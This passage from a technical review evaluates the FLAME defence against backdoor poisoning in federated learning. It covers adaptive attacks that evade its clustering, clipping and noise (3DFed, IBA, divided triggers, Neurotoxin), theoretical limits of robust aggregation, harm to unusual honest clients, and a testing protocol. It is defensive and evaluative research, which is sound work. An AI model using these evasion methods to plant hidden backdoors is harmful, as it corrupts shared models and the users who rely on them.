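IBA defeated all 13 defences on CIFAR-10, succeeding at least 67.7% of the time even when the data were evenly divided, so uneven data cannot be the main cause of the defences' failure there. On evenly divided traffic signs, six of the defences, including FLAME, held IBA's success rate to 10% or less. Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are easier to push from one class to another. They also used a different network for each dataset, so the difference in results might come from the network. With uneven traffic-sign data, only three defences kept IBA's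 success rate below 50%, and FLAME was not one of them.

These figures probably overstate FLAME's weakness when there is a server. Bouchiha and colleagues tested the Neurotoxin attack on smartphone motion data, with and without a server. With a server, FLAME and Multi-Krum held the backdoor's success rate to about 16–21%, and the backdoor did not persist. Without one, both defenses did worse, especially in larger networks. Once a client has absorbed part of a backdoor, it judges the next round's updates against its own contaminated model.

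The amount of local training made a large difference too. On uneven traffic-sign data, A3FL's success rate against FLAME was 10% when clients made one pass over their data per round, 36% with five passes and 48% with ten. Raising the number of images per training step from 16 to 64, which means fewer steps, lowered the success rate from 51% to 10%. With longer local training, honest clients' models drift further towards their own data before the filter compares them. An operator with uneven data can therefore try shorter local training before changing the defence, though training will then need more rounds of communication.

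In the benchmark's table, A3FL succeeded against FLAME 36.4% of the time on the traffic signs at α = 0.5. But when Bouchiha and colleagues varied α from 0.3 to 1.0 on the same data, it succeeded only 3–6% of the time at every value. These results are hard to reconcile, though the attack may have lasted for fewer rounds in the second test.

Biswas and colleagues explain why a defence that searches for triggers can still mistake an unusual honest client for an attacker. If most of a client's images show cats, its update pushes the model towards predicting "cat", as would a backdoor with that target. Their defence, ARGUS, has several neighbours of the same client independently reconstruct a possible trigger. The reconstructions resemble one another if the backdoor is real and look random if it is a false alarm. ARGUS kept the backdoor success rate below 7% and accuracy within five points of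 a defence given the identities of the malicious clients. Having each client rely only on its own reconstruction also stopped the backdoor, but severely reduced accuracy on uneven data. ARGUS is designed for small patches added to a picture, so it does not directly apply to semantic triggers.

### A limit on every defence of this kind

Research on Byzantine-robust learning, in which malicious clients may send anything, tries to minimise the honest clients' average loss. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no algorithm can always reach that minimum when honest clients' data differ. Let δ be the malicious share of clients and ζ² a bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient (the direction and steepness of the change in its loss) and the honest average. In the worst case, the remaining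 error is at least a constant times δζ², however long training continues.

An example with one weight shows why. Each client's loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the value that best fits its data. Eight clients behave as if their best value is 0, and two as if theirs is 4. The server knows that two of the ten are malicious, but not which two.

- If the two clients at 4 are malicious, the best weight for the honest clients is 0.
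- If the two at 4 are honest and two of the others are malicious, the honest clients are two at 4 and six at 0, so the best weight is 1.

The server receives the same information in both cases, so it has to choose the same weight. Its safest choice is 0.5, which gives an excess loss of 0.125 in either case. If the server drops the two outliers, its excess loss is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

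Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, made the bound more precise. They allow the spread of honest gradients to be up to G² + B²g², where g is the length of the average honest gradient. With f malicious clients out of n, the excess loss in the worst case is at least

(1 / 8μ) · f · G² / (n − (2 + B²) · f),

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. In the example, μ is 1, B is 0 and G² is 3 in the second case, so the bound is 2 × 3 / (8 × 6) = 0.125, exactly the error of the safest choice.

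The denominator reaches zero when the malicious share is 1/(2 + B²), and beyond that point no method can guarantee anything. The limit is one half if B is 0, but only a quarter if B² is 2. An honest majority may therefore not be enough when data differ. Allouah and colleagues gave each client digits from a single class and tested four robust rules, including Krum and the median. All four failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

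Mixing updates before filtering can reduce their spread. Karimireddy and colleagues put the updates into random buckets and average each bucket. But one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server averages random pairs, about 36% of the pairs contain a malicious update. With 30 malicious clients, the share rises to 51%, and FLAME would no longer have an honest majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that random buckets cannot guarantee a smaller spread in every round, and proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes nearest-neighbour mixing.

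If a large model can fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients shrink to zero together and the otherwise unavoidable error disappears. In that case, Karimireddy and colleagues expect malicious updates to stand out more towards the end of training. Relying on this is risky, however, because FLAME's filter missed the poisoned models even near convergence in a test on photographs split very unevenly among clients.

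The bound concerns average loss on honest data, not how often a backdoor will work. Karimireddy and colleagues state that their focus is overall accuracy and that backdoors remain an open problem. A model could have the lowest possible loss on honest data and still contain a backdoor with an artificial trigger, while the unavoidable error might be a small loss of accuracy without a backdoor. The bound also assumes that attackers can send any update. Against attackers who only change labels, plain averaging can do better than robust rules on uneven data, according to *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024).

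The reasoning behind the bound does apply to backdoors with natural triggers. Suppose one client has photographs of an airline's planes labelled "airplane" and another has similar photographs labelled "truck". Both updates are unusual, and the server has no examples to check the labels against. It can drop both and learn nothing about those planes, or keep both and risk the backdoor.

### Whose data the model stops learning from

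*Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports an experiment in which the attacker wanted Southwest Airlines planes classified as trucks, and ten honest clients also held pictures of Southwest planes. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round. Another defense, adding noise to the average of the updates, weakened the backdoor but reduced accuracy on the Southwest planes more than on other pictures.

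In a second experiment, 90 clients held random portions of CIFAR-10, and one of them also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected the updates from both the attacker and this client, so the model did badly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise the planes but also learned the backdoor.

Robust rules can ignore honest data even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on digits with 20 honest clients, making each digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, and the median of each weight 80.4%. The model trained with the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been similarly unbalanced, because such a model would score 20–30% on equal numbers of each digit. Using buckets of two raised Krum's accuracy to 93.3% and the median's to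 95.6%.

Malicious clients can make this worse without sending abnormal updates. When five of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates, accuracy on digit data split unevenly among clients was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum.

Robust aggregation can reduce the influence of large institutions as well as small ones. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules, not including FLAME, on three medical datasets divided by hospital or region. When clients weren't weighted by size, the robust rules gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data this was Switzerland, which had 6% of the training patients. In the cancer and skin-lesion data it tended to be the larger institutions, so the model learned less from the clients with the most data.

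Malkani also separated the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data, by pairing each attack with a matching run that left out the attacking hospital. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, rules that counted hospitals equally lost 7.5–10.4 percentage points from missing its data and another 2.3–3.8 from the attack. In the heart data, the loss from missing the largest hospital was 15.0–19.1 points.

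The same comparison shows how much harm a false alarm could do, because a filter that wrongly drops a large hospital in every round also loses all of that hospital's data. With six hospitals, the smallest majority FLAME can keep is four, so it can drop two even if all six are honest.

In security applications, the rare data may matter most. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined the median of each weight with noise that clients added for privacy. With no malicious clients, the lowest detection rate for any type of network attack was 0.75 times the highest without privacy noise, and 0.20 times the highest with strong privacy (ε = 1). All these tests used the median, so they show the effect of the noise but not how much the median contributed. Tory and colleagues describe their evidence as initial.

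### What an operator should log

Overall accuracy can stay high while the model fails a small group, and FLAME keeps no record of whom it drops. An operator therefore has to collect this information separately:

- **Admissions per client.** Record how often each client takes part and how often the server admits its update. *Attack of the Tails* used such counts to expose Krum's treatment of the ten honest clients.
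- **Accuracy per client and per class.** Record the lowest values as well as the average. *Attack of the Tails* divides the lowest client accuracy by the highest, so 1 means that the model works equally well for everyone.
- **Rejections among badly served clients.** *FUSE* (2026) measures how many honest updates its filter rejects from clients for whom the current model works poorly. The figure was between 0% and 9.7%, but the server had a small trusted dataset to help it.

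FLAME often admits little more than half of the updates, so a few rejections don't show that a client is being singled out. If each client had an independent 51% chance of admission in each round, the probability of ten rejections in a row would be about 0.08%, and this would happen by chance to about eight of 10,000 clients. Twenty in a row would be a strong sign that the filter is rejecting the client's updates because of its data or behaviour. Phones may take part too rarely for the operator to count rejections this way, so the operator would have to compare rejection rates between groups of clients, for example by language or region.

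The operator cannot tell from the log whether a client that the server keeps dropping is malicious or just unusual. The operator can ask a hospital to check its labels and equipment, or train once with the hospital and once without it, as Malkani did. If an attack is possible, training with the hospital is safe only in an isolated test. Small test sets make all these comparisons uncertain. Switzerland had 16 test patients in the heart data, so one patient changes its accuracy by about six percentage points.

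## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how FLAME works, but most of the attacks they tested are older than FLAME and do not use that knowledge. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and designs the malicious updates to get past it. Results against such attackers range from complete protection to complete failure, partly because the attacks differ and partly because research teams have tested different programs under the name FLAME.

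### Attacks that were not designed for FLAME

The table shows Nguyen and colleagues' main results, using the settings from the original attack papers. The distributed attack splits an artificial trigger among several malicious clients. Each client trains on one piece, such as a short bar, and the tester then shows the model the whole trigger. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs as triggers. The projected-gradient attack repeatedly moves the malicious model back towards the global one during training. Untargeted poisoning tries only to lower accuracy, without planting a backdoor.

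| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor success: no defence | Backdoor success: FLAME | Main-task accuracy: no defence | Main-task accuracy: FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Network traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
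| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Projected gradient | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Untargeted poisoning | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 46.7% | 91.3% |

FLAME held the backdoor success rate to 4% or less every time. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the undefended models differ so much. Under the distributed attack, the undefended model got only 57.4% of ordinary images right, which an operator would notice. FLAME raised this to 76.2%, still far below the 92.2% reported for CIFAR-10 without an attack.

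Nguyen and colleagues also varied the backdoors. FLAME stopped all 13 based on the Mirai malware in the traffic of 24 types of device, all five trigger sentences for the word-prediction model, and all 90 image backdoors that each make the model label one class as another. But a backdoor that relabels a whole class is easier to counter than one with an artificial trigger, because honest clients hold correctly labelled images of that class.

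Some of their tests did take the defence into account. In one, the attackers planted up to eight backdoors at once, which defeats a filter with two groups but did not defeat FLAME's filter. In another, on network traffic, the malicious clients added random noise to their models to confuse the clustering. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.034 changed the cosine distances without weakening the backdoor much, but FLAME kept the backdoor's success rate at 0% and accuracy at 100%.

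Clipping probably helped there. The network-traffic model has about 507,000 weights, so noise of 0.034 per weight has a total length of about 24 (0.034 × √507,000). Even a fixed clipping bound of 10 was too loose on this kind of data, so the server would have had to shorten such an update a great deal, shrinking the backdoor along with the noise.

### When the filter kept the wrong clients

The filter failed in the most informative of these tests. When malicious clients all poison the same fraction of their data, they tend to leave a gap between their updates and the honest ones, which helps HDBSCAN separate them. Nguyen and colleagues closed the gap by having each malicious client poison a random fraction of its data, between 5% and 20%. They again used network traffic, with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious.

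With filtering alone, none of the rejected updates were malicious, so the server admitted all 80 malicious ones. With all three steps, a reported 5.68% of the rejected updates were malicious, which fits 5 out of 88.

| Steps in use | Malicious updates admitted | Honest updates admitted | Malicious share of the admitted set | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 80 of 80 | 40 of 120 | 67% | 100% | 92.0% |
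| Filtering, clipping and noise | 75 of 80 | 37 of 120 | 67% | 0% | 100% |

The published table gives the honest share of the admitted updates as 33.04% with filtering alone and 33.33% with all three steps. These figures must be swapped to match whole numbers of clients, which give 40/120 (33.33%) with filtering alone and 37/112 (33.04%) with all three steps. Either way, about two thirds of the admitted updates were malicious.

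The filter therefore helped the attacker. It raised the maximum distance that malicious clients could move the average from 0.40S, when they were 80 of 200 clients, to 0.67S, when they were 75 of the remaining 112, where S is the clipping bound. Clipping and noise still stopped the strengthened attack.

Nguyen and colleagues say that malicious updates close to the honest ones have little impact, so the noise averages them out. But the same kind of updates gave the attack a 100% success rate when the server only filtered, so their impact was not small. Clipping may account for most of the improvement. Adding clipping and noise to the filtering raised accuracy from 92% to 100%. Random noise is unlikely to have caused that increase, but shortening overlong malicious updates could have. A run with clipping but no noise would have shown whether clipping was responsible.

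The result may not carry over to other tasks. FLAME's usual noise factor for network traffic is ten times its factor for images or text. The malicious clients also poisoned at most a fifth of their data, and an attacker could poison more.

### The dispute over 3DFed

In 2023, Li, Ye and colleagues published *3DFed*, an attack combining a training penalty that keeps the malicious model near the global one, noise that disguises the updates, and decoy models. They reported success rates against FLAME of 99.89% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on both MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They did not report main-task accuracy with FLAME in place.

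Nguyen and colleagues replied in an extended version of their paper that the penalty addresses only clipping and that *3DFed* does not account for clustering or noise. They also considered it very unlikely that one penalty setting could keep malicious updates below a clipping bound that changes every round.

Neither argument is decisive. An attack designed without considering noise can still survive it if the noise is too weak. To estimate the bound, an attacker can train a model honestly on its own data and measure the length of the resulting update, which Nguyen and colleagues accept it can do. Clipping shortens an update that slightly exceeds the bound but does not reject it.

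Their experiment is stronger evidence. They ran the published *3DFed* code against FLAME at least 50 times per setting, using different random seeds and starting from models at several stages of training.

| Dataset | Epochs of training before the attack | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 80.8% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 86.9% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 600 | 87.0% | 9.9% |
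| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 86.9% | 9.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.9% | 19.1% |
| MNIST | 20 | 99.1% | 20.4% |
| MNIST | 30 | 99.1% | 24.0% |
| MNIST | 50 | 99.1% | 29.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 61.1% | 0.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25 | 63.9% | 0.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 30 | 65.2% | 0.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 40 | 66.8% | 0.55% |

These rates are far below those Li and colleagues published. On Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 from epoch 400, they are close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes and 10% for ten. On these two datasets, the replication is strong evidence that FLAME works once the model is well trained.

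The first row is evidence against it. At epoch 200, the stage at which Li and colleagues had attacked, the backdoor worked more than half the time against the complete defence, in an experiment by the defence's designers. The average of 53.9% may also combine two very different outcomes. If every run had ended near either 99.9% or 9.9%, the attack would have succeeded fully in about 49% of runs.

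Any model trained from scratch has to pass through this early stage, and the attacker can choose when to join. Updates are longer then, so the clipping bound is looser, though the noise is also larger. Nguyen and colleagues do not investigate why the earlier model was vulnerable.

On MNIST, backdoor success rose from 19.1% to 29.2%, two to three times the level of guessing. This doesn't support their summary either, which says that success falls to that level as the model converges. Wan and colleagues' later tests, which may have left out clipping and noise, came closer to Li and colleagues' figures.

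An earlier dispute also arose from leaving out steps of the defence. In *More Is Better (Mostly)* (2022), Xu, Wang and colleagues attacked the federated training of graph neural networks, which learn from linked data such as social networks, and reported that they could get past FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues contacted them and learned that Xu's team had implemented only FLAME's clustering. Xu and colleagues corrected the claim in a later version. Their original result is still relevant to clustering alone, which the alignment test confirms can leave a backdoor with a 100% success rate.

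### An attacker who sees the honest updates first

Fenaux and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker that knows the defence and its settings, controls several clients, and sees all the honest updates of a round before sending its own. They compare this to cipher design, where a method that withstands the worst case also withstands weaker attackers.

The tests used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and a separate attack designed for each defence. The attack on FLAME uses malicious updates that stay inside the admitted cluster, are about as long as the clipping bound permits, and together plant a strong backdoor. This violates the assumption that updates similar to the honest ones in direction and length can plant only a weak backdoor. The table gives the number of malicious clients needed to push the success rate above 50%, and the results with eight malicious clients.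 All figures are averages of three runs.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor success with 8 | Main-task accuracy with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 100% | 84.6% |
| Fixed clipping bound | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 100% | 86.3% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Extra training on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 98.7% | 82.2% |
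| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 98.3% | 80.1% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | 99.3% | 78.6% |

FLAME resisted the attack longer than clipping or Krum alone, but not as long as Multi-Metrics, a filter that combines three measures of distance. Every defence in the table failed when eight clients were malicious, which is well under half of the clients.

The clipping limit, S, explains why so few malicious clients are enough. With 20 clients, the smallest majority FLAME can admit is 11. If both malicious clients are among them, they can move the average by 2/11 of S, or 0.18S, in one round. Eight can move it by 0.73S. Fenaux and colleagues do not state the noise factor they used, but at FLAME's usual setting for images, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.001S.

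The experiment proves that some updates can pass all three steps and plant a lasting backdoor, even though the attacker controls only a tenth of the clients. Its numbers don't predict how often a real attack would succeed, because an ordinary client can't see the others' updates before sending its own. A realistic attacker has to estimate the honest updates, for instance by training on the data of devices it has taken over.

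In other settings, the attack on FLAME needed more malicious clients. It needed four when the CIFAR-10 images were divided unevenly and eight on MNIST. Fenaux and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the simpler task and smaller network, which make a backdoor harder to hide. The result for uneven data is surprising, since a malicious update should be easier to hide when honest updates vary more. However, the success rate with two clients on even data was only just above the 50% threshold, so with three runs, chance may explain part of the difference.

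### Adding a second kind of defence

Fenaux and colleagues then followed FLAME with extra training on 2,000 clean images, which is about 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than one client holds. Their method needs high learning rates, which often made the weights grow out of control during plain retraining, so they limited the size of each training step.

With eight malicious clients, the combination reduced the backdoor success rate from 98.3% to 13.7%. Accuracy was 74.9%, about five percentage points lower than with FLAME alone. The backdoor success rate was 12.6% on unevenly divided data and 21.8% on MNIST. Neither part of the defence would have been enough alone, since a single malicious client could defeat the extra training if the updates weren't filtered first.

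Whether extra training worked depended on the first defence. It worked after FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics, although on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 26.9% of the time with Krum and 35.5% with Multi-Metrics. Fenaux and colleagues call these defences undefeated because the rates are below 50%, but rates this high would not satisfy most operators. After clipping at a fixed bound, four malicious clients still succeeded 67.9% of the time despite the extra training.

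The combination also may not have been tested against the strongest attack on it. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks they had designed for FLAME, arguing that the best attack on FLAME is also the best attack on the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants to get as far from the honest updates as the filter allows. That is true only if distance alone decides whether a backdoor survives the extra training. Yoo and Kwak showed with rare words that two backdoors of equal size can differ in how quickly ordinary training erases them. An attacker who also prepared for the extra training might therefore do better.

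### Dividing the trigger, or adding attackers

In November 2026, Lian and colleagues questioned whether tests like the one behind FLAME's 3.2% against the distributed attack measure the effect of coordination. Researchers had usually compared four clients, each holding a piece of the trigger, with one client holding all of it. The four clients also send four times as many malicious updates, so the comparison can't show whether dividing the trigger helps.

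Lian and colleagues therefore added a group of four clients that each use the whole trigger. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the attack succeeded 51.5% of the time with one attacker, 87.0% with four attackers using the whole trigger, and 86.4% with four using one piece each. The increase over a single attacker came almost entirely from adding attackers rather than from splitting the trigger.

Interpreting a result for the distributed attack thus requires knowing the number of malicious clients. In an audit of 15 papers that use this attack, Lian and colleagues found that the FLAME paper does not state how many clients carried it out, whether they took part in every round, or whether they scaled their updates. *BackFed*, a benchmark that Dao and colleagues published in 2025, also found the divided trigger weaker when both attacks controlled the same fraction of clients. According to Lian and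 colleagues, *BackFed* attributes this to random selection, which keeps clients with different pieces of the trigger from taking part in the same round.

Dividing the trigger among malicious clients did not help them evade FLAME. On CIFAR-10, when each malicious client used the whole trigger, FLAME admitted 21.8% of the malicious updates and the backdoor succeeded 27.7% of the time. When each used only a piece, these figures fell to 16.6% and 8.8%. The backdoor succeeded 17.8% of the time when neighbouring clients' pieces overlapped.

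These tests placed the trigger pieces close together, which was the weakest arrangement. Without a defence, moving the pieces to the four corners of the picture raised the divided attack's success rate by 28.5 percentage points, measured after 100 rounds of honest training, but raised the whole-trigger attack's by only 2.3 points. Lian and colleagues did not test the corner arrangement against FLAME.

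A model trained on pieces of a trigger also responds to a single piece. In Lian and colleagues' tests without a defence, the most effective piece alone typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. None of the 15 audited papers, including FLAME's, tested single pieces. A defence could in principle remove the response to the whole trigger but leave the response to a piece of it, though this did not happen in the repairs that Lian and colleagues tried.

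The attacks in this experiment did not adapt to FLAME. In 2022, Yang, Shu and Jia presented one that did. According to Lian and colleagues, the malicious clients jointly rotated and scaled their updates so that FLAME's filter caught fewer of them, while the backdoor still reached a high success rate. The test used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with data divided unevenly among clients. Four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, a much higher share than random selection would normally give.

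### Attacks that avoid what FLAME measures

Three kinds of attack exploit the fact that FLAME judges a whole update, one round at a time.

An attacker can confine the backdoor to a small part of the model, as Yoo and Kwak did with rare words. Angle and length describe the whole list of weights, so a concentrated change can leave both looking normal. Such attacks are not always stronger. Lian and colleagues tested their own version of Neurotoxin, another attack of this kind, on CIFAR-10 with one attacker and no defence. It did 8.3 percentage points worse than ordinary poisoning, though they caution that the original, properly tuned, might do better.

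An attacker can also fit the trigger to the model by choosing a pattern that the model already tends to confuse with the target class. The model then needs only a small change to confuse them reliably, and a small change is hard to filter out. IBA, which defeated FLAME on CIFAR-10 in Bouchiha and colleagues' tests of federated learning without a server, works this way. Such an attack breaks the assumption that a small change means a weak backdoor, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the honest updates.

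An attacker's third option is to keep attacking for many rounds, because small gains add up, as in the backdoor leakage that Wang and colleagues measured. The malicious clients in their study did not try to evade FLAME's clustering or clipping, so a deployment that trains indefinitely can be at risk even from an unsophisticated attacker.

### Language models

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME for text on a small model of an older type. The model had about 20 million weights and two LSTM layers, which read words in order. They trained it on data from 80,000 Reddit users with 150 to 500 posts each.

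Organisations that now train language models together usually fine-tune a much larger pretrained model. The evidence for FLAME does not cover this case. Fenaux and colleagues tested only images and left text and audio to future work. Lian and colleagues list divided text triggers in federated instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, as an open problem. *When the Aggregator Cheats* gives a reason for caution, because a noise factor of 0.001, the value FLAME uses for text, badly damaged training in its experiment with 8-billion-weight models.

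Measuring an attack's success is also harder when the model generates free text. A ten-label classifier that guesses at random gives the attacker's label about 10% of the time, but free text has no fixed list of answers from which to calculate such a baseline. The tester has to define what counts as the attacker's response, such as a false statement or a link, and check how often a clean model produces it.

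### How implementations differ

Some of the disagreement about FLAME comes from differences between implementations. Xu and colleagues left out clipping and noise. A team can also compare updates, although FLAME's formula compares whole models, or forget to enable the setting that lets the clustering library return a single cluster.

A test of FLAME can also use the wrong amount of noise. For images, FLAME sets the noise's standard deviation σ to the clipping bound multiplied by a factor λ of 0.001, but a programmer can easily set σ itself to 0.001. Lian and colleagues measured typical lengths of honest updates as 4.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.185 on MNIST, for which FLAME's rule would give σ = 0.0048 and σ = 0.00019. A fixed σ of 0.001 would be about a fifth of the intended noise on CIFAR-10, which makes FLAME look insecure, and more than five times the intended noise on MNIST, which makes it look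 inaccurate.

The same figures affect Lian and colleagues' comparison of FLAME with clipping and noise on CIFAR-10. For clipping with noise, they used σ = 0.0005, or about 0.0001 times the bound, while FLAME kept its own noise factor. If that was the usual 0.001, FLAME added about ten times as much noise. The noise, rather than the clustering, may have caused part of FLAME's advantage and part of its loss of accuracy.

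Changing the minimum cluster size alters the defence more fundamentally, because FLAME requires a majority to ensure that the admitted group includes honest clients. If the minimum were 34 out of 100 clients, 34 malicious clients could form their own cluster by sending nearly identical updates, and the server would need another rule for choosing between clusters.

Coding errors can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. When Lian and colleagues' code passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences, all 20 of their FLAME runs on CIFAR-10 broke down after six to eight rounds, while the other defences kept running and produced plausible but wrong numbers. Correcting the error lowered the backdoor success rate under Multi-Krum and raised it under FLTrust, where the share of malicious updates admitted rose from about 26% to about 60%.

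### A test protocol

An operator can test FLAME before deployment with simulated clients and a backdoor whose trigger is known. The disputes above suggest the following procedure.

1. Run the complete defence, with clustering, clipping and noise all switched on, and publish the code and settings. Then repeat the test without each step in turn, and once with no defence. These runs show which step stops the attack, which the alignment test could not.
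2. Let the attacker adapt. Keep the defence fixed and tune the attack against it, including how long the malicious clients train. In the undefended tests by Lian and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, the divided trigger trailed the whole one by 54 percentage points when malicious clients made two passes over their data, and was level with it at six.
3. Start the attack at several stages of training. A test that began only at epoch 400 would have missed the 53.9% on CIFAR-10.
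4. Use both even and uneven data, and a malicious share that the operator considers realistic. Select clients at random as the real system would, and record how many malicious ones actually take part in each round.
5. Repeat every setting with many random seeds and report each outcome as well as the average. If an attack works in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it completely 59% of the time, while 50 runs will miss it only 0.5% of the time.
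6. Measure the backdoor success rate on a clean model first, to find the level that counts as no attack. Use more than one trigger. If clients divide a trigger, test the pieces separately and try more than one arrangement.
7. Record the results of every round. The log should include main-task accuracy, backdoor success before and after the noise, the clipping bound, and the numbers of honest and malicious updates admitted. A 0% success rate with an admitted set that is two thirds malicious calls for a different response from a 0% success rate with a clean one.
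8. Continue with honest clients only for at least 100 rounds after the attack stops, and keep measuring.

Measuring the backdoor again after a period of honest training matters because success during an attack is a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 attack studies they reviewed did not report such a period. In their own tests without a defence, four malicious clients sent about 80 updates, either by taking part in all of 20 consecutive rounds or by joining at random over 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the concentrated attack had a success rate of 92.0% when it ended, compared with 87.0% for the slower attack. After 100 honest rounds, the rates had fallen to 32.0% for the concentrated attack and 53.2% for the slower one.
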